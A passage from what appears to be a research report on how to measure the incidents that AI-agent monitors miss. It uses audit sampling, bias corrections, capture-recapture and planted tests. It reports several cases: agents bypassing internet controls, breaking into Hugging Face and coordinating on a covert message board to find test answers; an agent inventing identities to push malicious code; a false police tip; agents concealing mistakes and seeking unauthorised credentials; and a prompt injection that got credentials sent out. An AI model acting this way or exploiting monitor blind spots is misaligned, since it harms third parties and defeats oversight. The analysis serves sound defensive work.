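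The user can also be deceived. In an exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code instructions that included sending out secret login details. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. A classifier that checks for the user's consent would have found that consent, because the instructions came from the user. Anthropic concluded that only limits on which files the agent can read and where it can send data would reliably stop such an attack. By August, it had also designed the classifier never to approve data theft, even at the user's request.

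## What do AI labs report about misses by the monitors on their own agents?

AI labs use agents for much of their own work, including writing code, training new models and testing them. A misaligned agent could misuse its access, for example by sabotaging research into the risks of AI. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore run monitors that read records of their internal agents' actions. GovAI knew of no other company that had published information about such monitoring.

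### OpenAI's results on recorded incidents

In October 2026, OpenAI described its layered monitoring system, which also sends a random 5% of unflagged activity for review. If 100 harmful events went unflagged, the sample would include about five of them, so it is more useful for estimating how many harmful events the monitors miss than for catching those events.

OpenAI also tested the system on incidents it had already recorded, and reported how many the system caught at each level of seriousness:

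| Level of response | Share of recorded incidents | Implied count, if there were 93 |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 79.6% | 74 |
| Security investigation | 90.3% | 84 |
| Misalignment investigation | 91.4% | 85 |

The shares add up to more than 100%, so the levels must overlap, with an urgent incident also counting at the two lower levels. The counts are inferred from OpenAI's percentages, including those for other models below, and 93 is the smallest number of incidents that fits them all. On this reading, 74 incidents were urgent, 10 more reached a security investigation, one more reached a misalignment investigation, and 8 reached none of these.

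The gap between 79.6% and 91.4% matters because agents act quickly. In the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI's agents took about a day to go from running their first commands on Hugging Face's servers to controlling several of its computing clusters. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), staff who receive one of the most severe alerts must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. An incident that the system marks only for investigation may wait longer. The urgent figure, 79.6%, is therefore the better guide to whether OpenAI would stop a fast-moving incident, while the 91.4% better indicates whether it would learn of the incident at all. Some of the recorded incidents may not have needed an urgent response, in which case the 79.6% understates how well the system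 performed.

OpenAI tested three models as the monitor, and they flagged 20.4%, 63.4% and 79.6% of known incidents as urgent. If there were 93 incidents, that is 19, 59 and 74 of them. A team that chose a monitor by price and speed alone could end up with the weakest of the three and not notice its misses, since that model would also send staff the fewest urgent alerts about real incidents. OpenAI could see the difference because it already knew which incidents the monitors should catch.

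Ninety-three incidents are enough to distinguish a monitor that catches 20% of them from one that catches 80%, but not to measure either rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval around a catch rate of 79.6% runs from about 70% to 87%. It would be wider if several incidents came from the same episode, because a monitor that catches one of them will probably catch the others.

### Why recorded incidents can overstate recall

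Verification bias can inflate recall here as well, because an incident has to be found before anyone can record it.

Suppose agents cause 100 incidents and the monitor would catch 60. The company records all 60 but learns of only 8 of the other 40. Testing the monitor on these 68 recorded incidents gives a recall of 60 ÷ 68, or 88%, when the true figure is 60%.

The size of the error depends on how likely a missed incident is to enter the record compared with a caught one. If *m* is the measured recall and *q* is that relative likelihood, then:

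true recall = m·q ÷ (1 − m + m·q)

Applied to OpenAI's highest and lowest levels, the formula gives these results:

| Chance that a missed incident is recorded, relative to a caught one | True recall if the test gives 79.6% | True recall if the test gives 91.4% |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 80% | 91% |
| Half | 66% | 84% |
| One fifth | 44% | 68% |
| One tenth | 28% | 52% |

Nobody can tell from the record which row is right, because that depends on the incidents missing from it. The test could also make the monitor look worse than it is. A company may write up an embarrassing failure in detail but close a routine catch without adding it to the test set, and missed incidents would then be over-represented.

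After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI used what it had learned to improve its monitor's recall on the kinds of behaviour involved. This tuning was sensible, but it is another reason for caution, because the incident is now a weaker test of how the monitor would handle something new.

OpenAI also evaluates the system with simulated attacks, red-teaming and audits of current internal traffic. Audits address the bias in the record most directly, because they can find incidents that nobody had noticed.

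### What outsiders can work out

GovAI argues that outsiders cannot judge how well either company's monitoring works as a whole. Both companies use synthetic attacks, which are transcripts written to contain harmful actions that a misaligned agent might take. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag these transcripts but, as GovAI notes, not how many pass the later filters and reach a human reviewer. If monitors flagged 95% of attacks and later filters dropped a quarter of those, only about 71% of attacks would reach a reviewer.

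OpenAI had also cited as evidence that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged. GovAI replies that this means little if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour. A monitor could catch everything employees flag and still miss all subtle misbehaviour, which would be an extreme case of the bias in recorded incidents.

The October figures address part of this criticism. They show that the system misses some known incidents, which a perfect score against employees' reports could not show. An incident also counts as caught only if it reaches a level that calls for a response, so the figures should include incidents dropped by the automated layers as well as those missed by the first monitor. This is much closer to end-to-end recall than a count of flags is.

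These percentages don't account for human review or monitor coverage. A reviewer can wrongly dismiss an incident that the system has passed on. Coverage is missing because, to compare three models on the same incidents, OpenAI must have run old records through each of them, which gives the monitor every incident. In real use, an incident may occur where no monitor is running. If monitors covered 80% of incidents and caught 79.6% of those as urgent, they would catch only about 64% of all incidents as urgent, even if reviewers made no mistakes.

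OpenAI has described its past monitoring coverage in words rather than numbers. It says that before the July break-in, its monitors ran on "many" of its largest reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns from rewards, and on "a significant majority" of its internal coding-agent use. Even an exact share of use would not show the share of *harmful* events covered, which is the measure that matters. A company could monitor 90% of its agents' activity and still miss most of the harm if the other 10% were the riskiest work.

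After the break-in, OpenAI tightened its rules and now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For its Astra-class models, it also requires monitoring for all other work in which the model can use tools. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026), an outside test of the system as it stood in July, had also found gaps in coverage.

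For now, the best public evidence on detection lag comes from individual incidents.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. Agents in these tests bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and of Hugging Face's. Many were looking for answers to the test. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had set up without permission.

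OpenAI's monitors were not running on these evaluations. In terms of the four stages on an event's path, coverage was zero, so the agent monitors' end-to-end recall was also zero, however good they were. The gap was dangerous because OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to test their capabilities and had given them tasks that rewarded breaking into software.

OpenAI gives this sequence:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
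|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message for other agents during a training run |
| Late May | An internal team notices message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 4–5 July | Agents' activity causes an outage, and the security team opens an incident |
| 8 July | OpenAI has rebuilt the affected service, but agents regain internet access and set up a new message board |
| 11 July | Agents run commands on Hugging Face's servers |
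| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly discloses an intrusion |
| 19 July | A security alert at OpenAI flags unusual use of credentials |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion |

OpenAI's alert came 8 days after its agents breached Hugging Face's servers and 68 days after the first message between agents. Hugging Face had announced the intrusion three days before the alert. The discovery that OpenAI's agents were responsible came 9 days after the breach.

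The alert came from ordinary security monitoring, which looks for odd behaviour by accounts and machines and does not depend on anyone reading what the agents are thinking or doing. An organisation with agent monitors therefore still benefits from older kinds of detection, which may cover activity that the agent monitors do not.

People had seen part of the problem in May, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand how much the agents were communicating. Their team blocked one route that agents had used to gain extra access, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, which happened to wipe the board. The evaluations then resumed. A chart of resolution times would show an incident closed in about three days, although the agents' underlying behaviour had not changed. Better monitoring would not have been enough without rules for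 who must be told and who can stop a run. OpenAI has since written clearer rules.

OpenAI later ran its monitors on the records and concluded that the system it had in August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is good evidence that gaps in coverage were a large part of the failure, but weaker evidence about the monitors' recall in general, since OpenAI knew by then what the agents had done. OpenAI also found that Auto-review, its check on coding agents' actions, would have flagged many of the dangerous actions, but it did not report what share.

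The case fits the crowding-out claim only in part. Nobody counted the misses in unmonitored work until one of them harmed another company. But OpenAI says it reduced safeguards in these tests to measure what its models could do. It does not mention saving time or money on monitoring, and the account does not establish whether such savings played a part.

After OpenAI saw a serious miss, it slowed its work considerably to prevent another. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, moved staff to security and safety, and used more computing power for monitoring. In late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI describes the cost and the delays to its research as significant.

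### A network alert at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, also had an incident in the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* describes an exercise in which seven models attempted hacking challenges on simulated networks, in 122 runs. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters, as it usually did for such tests.

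On 28 July, AISI's security team received an alert about data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reading the agent's activity within minutes. They found that it had proposed malicious code to a real open-source project, and they stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

AISI then reviewed all 122 runs, using automated scans and expert readings of the records. It found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2, in 1 of its 35 runs (3%). In the most serious case, the agent invented identities and used them to press a volunteer who maintained the project to accept its code. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

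The behaviour took place between 25 and 28 July, so the detection lag was at most about three days. The alert led staff to one run. AISI found the rest by checking the runs that had raised no alarm, a step that selective verification leaves out. This was manageable with 122 runs, but a lab whose agents complete many thousands of sessions a day could not have experts read them all.

AISI was lucky that the agent used Tor. AISI's general network monitoring detected that traffic, but nothing had been set up to monitor the evaluation itself while it ran. An agent that did similar harm through ordinary web traffic might have continued for longer. AISI has since begun to add live monitoring that can flag or block actions outside a test's scope, and is auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed.

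AISI says it left this gap because it had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved. The access was reasonable at first, since the agents needed to download tools and AISI wanted realistic tests, but it became dangerous with more capable models.

The setting and the tasks were unusual. Some instructions were misconfigured, which led the agent to believe that it could not finish without going beyond the intended scope. The rate of 10 in 122 therefore does not show how often agents misbehave in ordinary use.

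### A false tip found two months later

A third case from July took much longer to become public. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most instances, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

In one of these cases, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) puts the delay in detecting and reporting the tip at two months, which the police called "unacceptable". Detection alone may have taken somewhat less time, since the two months include the time Anthropic took to report the tip.

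| Incident | Start of the harmful activity | Detection lag |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | 11 July | 8 days to the alert, 9 days to the link with OpenAI's agents |
| Agents in AISI's tests | 25 July | Up to about 3 days |
| Claude's false tip to the police | July | About two months |

The two shorter lags ended when a security system detected technically unusual activity, such as odd use of credentials or traffic through Tor. Filling in a form on a public website is not technically unusual. The tip was also marked as spam, so it did little visible damage and the police had no obvious reason to trace it and complain. An organisation will find this kind of event only by reading what its agents did.

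Anthropic described the impact of the incidents as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which makes some tests harder to run. Like OpenAI and AISI, it tightened its restrictions after incidents had been discovered.

Three incidents are not enough to estimate a typical detection lag. They became public because someone found them, and incidents that are still hidden have longer lags by definition.

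### Incidents disclosed long after the event

*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes cases in which OpenAI's models concealed mistakes, looked for credentials they had no permission to use, and uploaded files to the public internet without asking. OpenAI disclosed the incidents together in September 2026, and the earliest dated from October 2025.

About eleven months therefore passed between the earliest event and its disclosure. OpenAI took at most that long to detect the event, and may have known about it for some time before publishing it. Outsiders cannot tell a delay in detection from a delay in disclosure. Either way, a customer deciding in the spring of 2026 whether to trust OpenAI's monitoring could not have taken the October incident into account.

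OpenAI told Fried and Sabin that the incidents happened because it lacked sufficient security controls to catch them and because its models had improved faster than it expected. Fried and Sabin add that many security experts think basic security controls could have prevented many such incidents. If so, some of the failures had little to do with the difficulty of judging an agent's intentions, and a better monitor model would not have been the simplest way to prevent them.

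OpenAI now lets any employee report a suspected incident and, if overruled, take the matter to senior leadership. It has also set deadlines for disclosure. Fried and Sabin report that it will publish cases that are ready for disclosure within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases, especially those involving other companies, will take longer. The deadlines apply only once someone has noticed an incident, so they shorten the delay in reporting but not the detection lag.

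Kai Chen, a research lead at OpenAI, told Fried and Sabin that the disclosures were voluntary because the industry has no common framework with explicit standards. Without such standards, readers again face Akerlof's problem of hidden quality, with the added difficulty that a company looking harder for misses will have more incidents to publish and may appear less safe than a competitor that does not look. Readers cannot use counts of disclosed incidents to rank the labs unless they also know how much activity each lab monitored and how thoroughly it checked what its monitors had cleared.

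## How can misses be estimated from the events a monitor cleared?

An organisation can estimate its monitor's misses by reviewing some of the events the monitor cleared. If reviewers choose those events by a known rule, the events form an audit sample, and the reviewers can work out how many misses the unread events probably contain.

### Random samples

The simplest rule is to choose cleared events for review at random, so that each has the same chance of being picked. If reviewers read one cleared event in 20 and find three misses, the best estimate for all the cleared events is 60 misses.

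Random sampling works poorly when misses are rare. In the weekly example, a random sample of 1,000 cleared events would take 167 hours to read and would probably contain none of the 5 misses.

If reviewers find no misses in n randomly chosen cleared events, a team can still estimate an upper limit on the share of cleared events that are misses. The rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, puts the 95% upper bound at about 3/n. If a share p of the cleared events are misses, the chance of drawing n events without finding one is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

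If a sample of 1,000 cleared events contains no misses, the upper bound on the miss rate is 0.3%, or about 300 misses a week. The monitor caught 15 harmful events, so its recall could be anywhere from 5% to 100%. To show that recall was at least 50%, the team would have to read about 20,000 cleared events without finding a miss.

Sampling every week tightens the bound. If the team reads 1,000 events a week for 13 weeks and finds nothing, the upper bound falls to about 23 misses a week, and recall is at least about 40%. This assumes the monitor and the mix of attacks stay the same for the whole quarter. If the team changes the monitor's threshold or model halfway through, it has two shorter samples instead of one long one.

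A larger audit will usually find some misses. Suppose the team reads 5% of its cleared events, the share of unflagged activity that OpenAI sends for review. Over 13 weeks, the sample would include about 3 of the 65 misses. Finding 3 gives an estimate of 60 misses and, with 195 catches over the same period, an estimated recall of 76%. The true figure is 75%, but the team could not be sure its estimate was that close, because the 95% interval runs from about 12 to 175 misses, which corresponds to recall between 53% and 94%. The audit also has a 4% chance of including none of the 65 misses.

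Even this rough estimate would occupy about 21 full-time staff, because a 5% audit means reading almost 5,000 events a week. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) describes the same problem for an AI scanner that looks for violations in agent transcripts. It calculates that 100 known violations are enough to measure a recall of about 85% to within 8.5 percentage points, but notes that collecting them by random sampling is laborious when violations are rare. In the weekly example, 100 harmful events occur every five weeks. The monitor misses about 25 of them, and a team would have to read nearly 500,000 cleared events to find them all.

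### Sampling by suspicion score

Many monitors give each event a suspicion score, and some missed attacks will have scored just below the threshold. Suppose 4 of the 5 misses are in the top-scoring 1% of cleared events, which is 995 events. Reading those takes about as long as reading 1,000 cleared events chosen at random, but it finds 4 misses instead of an average of 0.05.

The team still knows only that there were at least 4 misses. The other 98,490 cleared events might contain one more or 50. An attack the monitor fails to recognise will get a low score, and a skilled attacker will try to get one, so the team also has to read a random sample of the low-scoring events.

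To combine the two groups, the team gives each miss it finds a weight of one divided by its chance of selection. A miss in the top 1% counts once, because the team reads all of those events. If the team also reads 1,000 of the 98,490 low-scoring events, each miss there counts 98.5 times. The result in the example depends on whether the fifth miss is in the low-scoring sample:

| Low-scoring sample | Chance | Estimated misses |
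|---|---|---|
| Does not contain the fifth miss | 99% | 4 |
| Contains the fifth miss | 1% | 102.5 |

The estimates average 5 over many weeks, which is correct, but the estimate for any single week is either slightly too low or far too high. The upper bound also barely improves. By the rule of three, finding no misses in a sample of 1,000 low-scoring events still allows for up to about 295 misses among all the low-scoring events. Reading high-scoring events is a good way to find misses and learn from them, but showing that few misses remain requires reading low-scoring events.

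The chance of selection can also rise gradually with the risk score. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest does this to estimate what share of views go to content that breaks its rules. Pinterest also gives items with more views a higher chance of selection, and it adds a small constant to every score so that even the safest-looking item can be selected.

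For the same number of reviews, Pinterest's samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples chosen by views alone. The estimates correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports, which is further evidence that complaints are a poor measure of what a monitor misses.

Relying too heavily on the score can make the estimate less precise. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, making selection proportional to the score narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. Using the fourth power of the score made the interval 2.9 times as wide as using the score itself, because a few unlikely selections carried very large weights. When the researchers made the score less accurate, the estimate remained correct on average, but its interval became up to 63% wider.

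Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, tested a method that first divides decisions into groups and then samples by score within each group. One of their six datasets was a private set of 342,035 decisions, of which 0.44% were wrong. With 500 reviewed decisions, the average squared error of their estimate was 6.3 times smaller than with random sampling, which would have needed about 3,000 reviews to do as well.

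The advantage varied between datasets. With 2,500 reviews of the private set, sampling by score without the groups did about as well as the full method. On a small set of breast cancer cases, sampling by score alone did slightly worse than random sampling. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro were estimating all errors, including false alarms, not only misses. Errors in the private set were nearly 90 times as common as misses among the cleared events in the weekly example, so a security team could not expect 500 reviews to be enough.

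### The Begg and Greenes correction

Medical researchers use similar arithmetic to correct for verification bias. Begg and Greenes proposed a method that assumes the patients who had the reference test are typical of all patients with the same screening result. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* illustrates it with an invented group of 500 patients who have a scan for cancer:

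| Scan result | Patients | Had a biopsy | Cancers found | Estimated cancers in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 50 ÷ 75 × 100 = 66.7 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 5 ÷ 40 × 400 = 50 |

Among the patients who had a biopsy, the scan's recall is 50 ÷ 55, or 91%. After the correction, it is 66.7 ÷ 116.7, or 57%. The uncorrected figure is too high because doctors biopsied three-quarters of the patients with abnormal scans but only a tenth of those with normal ones.

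The correction is unreliable when reviewers find few misses. If the 40 biopsies after normal scans had found two cancers, the corrected recall would be 77%. With one cancer it would be 87%, and with none it would be 100%. A study of a test for the virus that causes cervical cancer reported a corrected recall of 100% because it had found no false negatives. Finding one would have reduced it to 70%.

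By contrast, a study of a heart scan found 32 false negatives and reported a corrected recall of 65%. Recall would still have been 68% with 25 false negatives, or 62% with 40. The precision of the estimate therefore depends mainly on how many misses the reviewers find. If a quarterly audit finds 3 misses, its estimate is much closer in precision to the cervical study's than to the heart study's, even though reviewers have read about 65,000 events.

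The correction also fails if reviewers had a special reason to check certain events. Suppose staff check 40 cleared events because users complained about them, and find that 2 were harmful. Applying that 5% rate to all 99,485 cleared events gives about 5,000 misses a week, which is far too high because events that draw complaints are more likely to be harmful. A team should investigate complaints, but it has to keep those reviews out of the random sample.

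For a similar reason, a team cannot calculate recall from misses that reviewers happen to notice during other work. *Four Ledgers, Not One Score* (2026), a paper on evaluating AI judges in biomedicine, argues that items reviewers add can represent a detector's misses only if the search for misses was documented and sufficiently complete.

### Elusion tests in legal document review

Lawyers have argued in court about how to carry out such audits. In a lawsuit, each side may have to hand over every document relevant to the other side's requests. Software ranks the documents by likely relevance, and people read from the top of the ranking until few relevant ones are appearing. They may then use an elusion test to estimate how many relevant documents remain unread.

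The team draws a random sample from the documents it judged irrelevant, and reviewers count the relevant ones in the sample. The team scales up that count to estimate how many relevant documents it missed. It then calculates recall by dividing the number of relevant documents it found by the sum of that number and the estimated number missed.

*Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology-Assisted Review* (O'Halloran, McManus and colleagues, 2024) compared this test with a fuller check on 169,000 documents from an Irish lawsuit. In the fuller check, an independent reviewer who did not know the earlier decisions read samples from the unread pile and from the documents barristers had already marked relevant or irrelevant. The researchers obtained both results for six requests. They also asked an independent reviewer to reread the elusion samples.

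| Request | Recall by elusion test | Same sample, independent reviewer | Recall by fuller check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 94% | 65% |
| 3 | 89% | 98% | 69% |
| 4 | 40% | 54% | 54% |
| 5 | 40% | 32% | 24% |
| 7 | 67% | 93% | 42% |
| 9 | 91% | 40% | 55% |

The elusion test overstated recall by 16 to 36 percentage points for five requests and understated it by 14 points for the other. For request 9, the result fell from 91% to 40% when a different person read the same sample. Two of the researchers had developed a rival to the software under test, but that does not explain the gap between the two readings.

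O'Halloran and colleagues point out that the original reviewers often read the elusion sample themselves. They know the review is nearly over and that the sample is not supposed to contain anything relevant, so they have a reason to find nothing.

The test also assumes that every earlier decision by a reviewer was correct. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* gives an invented example with five million documents. Reviewers mark 250,000 as relevant and 750,000 as irrelevant, and leave the other four million unread. An elusion test estimates that the unread pile contains 80,000 relevant documents, which gives a recall of 250,000 ÷ 330,000, or 76%. But samples from the two reviewed groups show that only 225,000 of the documents marked relevant really were, and that reviewers marked 300,000 relevant ones as irrelevant. The true recall is then 225,000 ÷ 605,000, or 37%.

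The article's author advises plaintiffs' lawyers, who usually benefit from stricter tests, but a real review has since produced a similar gap. Cameron's *Gen AI TAR* describes a 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave in which a 24-person team using ranking software found 64% of the relevant documents in a collection of 45,004. According to ACEDS, the elusion test for that review had put recall at 100%. The test's sample of the unread pile contained no relevant documents, because the losses that mattered came from reviewers who had read relevant documents and marked them irrelevant. In April 2025, a US judge in a lawsuit over insulin prices rejected a company's plan to rely on an elusion sample alone and ordered it to sample all the groups.

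The sample can also be too small. O'Halloran and colleagues give 2,395 documents as a typical size. JD Supra's *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample* criticises lawyers for choosing a standard confidence level and margin of error without considering how rare relevant documents are in their data. In the weekly example, finding no misses in a sample of 2,395 cleared events would still be consistent with about 125 misses a week.

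A security team that samples only cleared events makes the same mistake as a lawyer who relies on an elusion test, because it leaves out attacks that the monitor flagged and a reviewer dismissed. Those dismissals are also one of the cheapest places to look. Suppose, as before, that reviewers wrongly dismiss 3 of the 15 harmful events among the flags, and that 4 of the 5 harmful events that the monitor cleared are in the top-scoring 1%. Rereading each group in full would take this long:

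| Group | Events | Hours to read | Misses found | Hours per miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags that reviewers dismissed | 503 | 84 | 3 | 28 |
| Top-scoring 1% of cleared events | 995 | 166 | 4 | 41 |
| All other cleared events | 98,490 | 16,415 | 1 | 16,415 |

The team could reread all the dismissed flags, read the top-scoring cleared events, and take a small random sample of the rest. These groups don't include harmful events outside the monitor's coverage, so the team would still need to sample the raw logs to find those.

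### Comparing two detectors

A team can also estimate its misses without reading any cleared events, by comparing the monitor with a second detector. The method, called capture-recapture, comes from ecology. To estimate how many fish live in a lake, researchers catch some, mark and release them, and later check what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose the monitor finds 15 harmful events, and another channel, such as a team that hunts for attacks in the raw logs, finds 8. If 6 of the 8 were among the monitor's 15, the monitor caught 75% of the events the other channel found. Its recall is also about 75% if those 8 are typical of all harmful events.

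Chapman's formula makes a small adjustment that improves the estimate when the counts are low. If n₁ and n₂ are the numbers found by each detector and m is the number found by both, then:

estimated total = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) ÷ (m + 1) − 1

In the example, the formula gives 16 × 9 ÷ 7 − 1, or about 19.6 harmful events. The monitor's estimated recall is 15 ÷ 19.6, or 77%. Together the detectors found 17 different events, so the formula implies that two or three were missed by both. With such small numbers, the total could plausibly be anywhere from 17 to 25, which puts recall between about 60% and 88%.

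If all 8 events were also among the monitor's 15, the formula would give 16 × 9 ÷ 9 − 1 = 15, which implies no misses. It would give this result whether the monitor had caught everything or both detectors recognised only the obvious attacks. If 30 more attacks used a technique that neither detector recognises, the counts of 15, 8 and 6 would not change. The estimate would stay at 19.6, although there would then be 50 harmful events and the monitor's recall would be 30%.

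Two AI monitors may well share such blind spots. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) tested monitors that look for harmful requests to a chatbot, each set to flag 1% of ordinary messages. Each caught a larger share of the harmful requests that the chatbot refused than of those it answered. Two monitors that both do best on the easy cases will catch many of the same requests, so a team that compared them would overestimate the recall of each.

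Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, measured how much a shared weakness can matter. The study estimated how many AI agent actions were missing from every log, which is a failure of coverage. In the main test, Theodoro replayed recorded agent sessions while shutting down the programs that forwarded log records, and compared each estimate with a complete count.

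Theodoro got good estimates by comparing the activity logs with a different kind of record, the final state of the system the agents had worked on. The 95% interval contained the true number of actions in 269 of 277 runs. Another 23 runs broke the study's rules, such as those on timing, and counting them all as failures lowers the success rate from 97% to 90%. With the two activity logs alone, the interval contained the true number in only 10 of the 277 runs. Both logs had lost records during the same outages, so comparing them revealed little about what was missing from both.

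A team can't tell from the results that this has happened. In one simulation, Theodoro made logs lose records a fifth more often for actions that left no trace in the final state. The share of intervals containing the true number fell from about 95% to 19%, but the intervals barely widened. A team therefore has to look at how its detectors work to judge whether they are independent. A model that reads transcripts and an alarm for unusual network traffic are a better pair than two models reading the same transcripts.

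The second detector must also search all activity. If the hunting team looks only at events the monitor cleared, it cannot find any that the monitor caught, so m is zero by design. With 15 and 8 events found, the formula would then give a meaningless estimate of 143 harmful events.

False alarms from the second detector also inflate the estimate. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), a study of links between mathematical results, notes that false entries in one list raise the estimated total in proportion. In the example, if the 2 events that only the hunters found are harmless, the estimate falls from 19.6 to 15. Someone has to confirm every event on both lists before the team uses the formula.

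### Errors by the reviewer

An audit also depends on reviewers recognising missed attacks when they read them. If a team knows that its reviewers recognise only 80% of the missed attacks in a sample, it can correct for this by dividing its estimate by 0.8, so an estimate of 60 misses becomes 75.

Reviewers do worse if they can see that the monitor cleared the event. If auditors overlooked 46% of misses when they saw the verdict and 17% when they did not, as the analysts in Bono's trial did, the 65 misses in a quarter would look like this on average:

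| Auditors | Estimated misses | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise every miss | 65 | 75% |
| Do not see the monitor's verdict | 54 | 78% |
| See the monitor's verdict | 35 | 85% |

RTInsights' *When the Monitoring AI Is Usually Right, Your Team Stops Watching* (2026) recommends that people who do not work on the alert queue review cleared events on a fixed schedule, as if the monitor had given no verdict. This is a consultant's advice, not a tested procedure, but Bono's results support hiding the verdict.

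Having two people review the same sample independently can reveal some of their errors. Suppose one reviewer finds 8 misses and the other finds 7, with 6 in common, and a third person confirms that all 9 are real. The first reviewer overlooked at least one miss and the second at least two. If their errors were independent, Chapman's formula estimates a total of 9.3 misses, so few escaped both reviewers.

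If the reviewers' errors were not independent, 9 is only a minimum. Two reviewers with the same training may both overlook a new technique or not know about a rule that an agent broke. Double review therefore gives a lower bound on the number of misses in the sample and an upper bound on each reviewer's ability to recognise them. Planted tests can measure that ability more directly, because the team knows the right answers in advance.

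Reviewers can also mistake harmless events for misses. A weekly 5% audit contains only one real miss every four weeks on average. If reviewers wrongly call one harmless event in 1,000 harmful, they will report about 5 false misses every week, and each one will add 20 to the estimate. A second person should therefore confirm every reported miss before the team scales up the count.

### Using AI to read the sample

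An AI model can read far more cleared events than people can. Dobi and colleagues report that using a language model cut Pinterest's cost per label by about 95%. But they warn that if only 0.1% of content breaks a rule and the model wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless content, about half of the violations it reports will be false.

Misses in the weekly example are even rarer. Suppose an AI auditor reads all 99,485 cleared events, recognises 90% of the misses and wrongly labels 0.1% of the harmless events as misses. It will report about 104 misses, of which only 4 or 5 are real.

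*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes a general correction called prediction-powered inference. People label a small random sample that the AI has also labelled, calculate the AI's average error, and subtract it from the AI's result. The corrected estimate is right on average, however many errors the AI makes, but it can be useless for rare events. If people check 1,000 random events in the example, each false label they find lowers the estimate of 104 by about 99.5. On average they will find one, which brings the estimate to about 5, the right answer. If they find none, the estimate stays at 104, and if they find two, it falls to −95.

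Choosing more carefully which items people label can reduce the number of labels needed. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) estimated how many headlines in a collection contained misinformation. Its method needed 616 human labels to reach a given precision, compared with 742 for the best alternative. But 55% of those headlines were misinformation, so the result does not show how much labelling the method would save when harm is rare.

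A security team would do better to have people check all 104 events that the AI auditor reported. This would take about 17 hours and confirm 4 or 5 misses. People would also need to check a random sample of the events that both the monitor and the auditor cleared, since both may have missed the same attacks. An auditor that recognises 90% of harmful events in general may recognise a much smaller share of those that a similar model has missed.

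Harmful omissions may be especially hard for both to detect. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found that language models were better at detecting false additions to clinical notes than omissions. An AI auditor could have similar trouble noticing that a coding agent skipped a required review, and people would then have to compare the agent's record with a list of required steps.

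## How well do planted tests measure misses?

A planted test is a harmful-looking case, with a known answer, that a team inserts among real events. If the team plants 100 cases and its system catches 75, the estimated recall is 75%, with a 95% interval of about 66% to 82%. When misses are rare, a random audit would take far more work to estimate recall as precisely.

The miss rate estimated from planted tests applies to real events only if those events are as hard to catch as the planted ones, which include only events that someone thought to plant. An audit doesn't need that assumption because the misses it finds are real.

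### Airport screening

Many airports test their baggage screeners with threat image projection (TIP), which inserts a stored image of a bomb, gun or knife into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. TIP systems typically do this to 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the threat was planted. If it was, the screener checks the bag again without the added image. If not, staff search the bag. The screeners' hit rate is the share of planted images they find, which is their recall on the planted cases.

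Airports also run covert tests, in which someone tries to take a prohibited item through the checkpoint. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods at a European airport, using about 1.2 million TIP results from 728 screeners over four years and the results of 1,184 covert tests. Screeners who found more of the planted images also did better in the covert tests. A hit rate one standard deviation higher went with almost 50% higher odds of passing.

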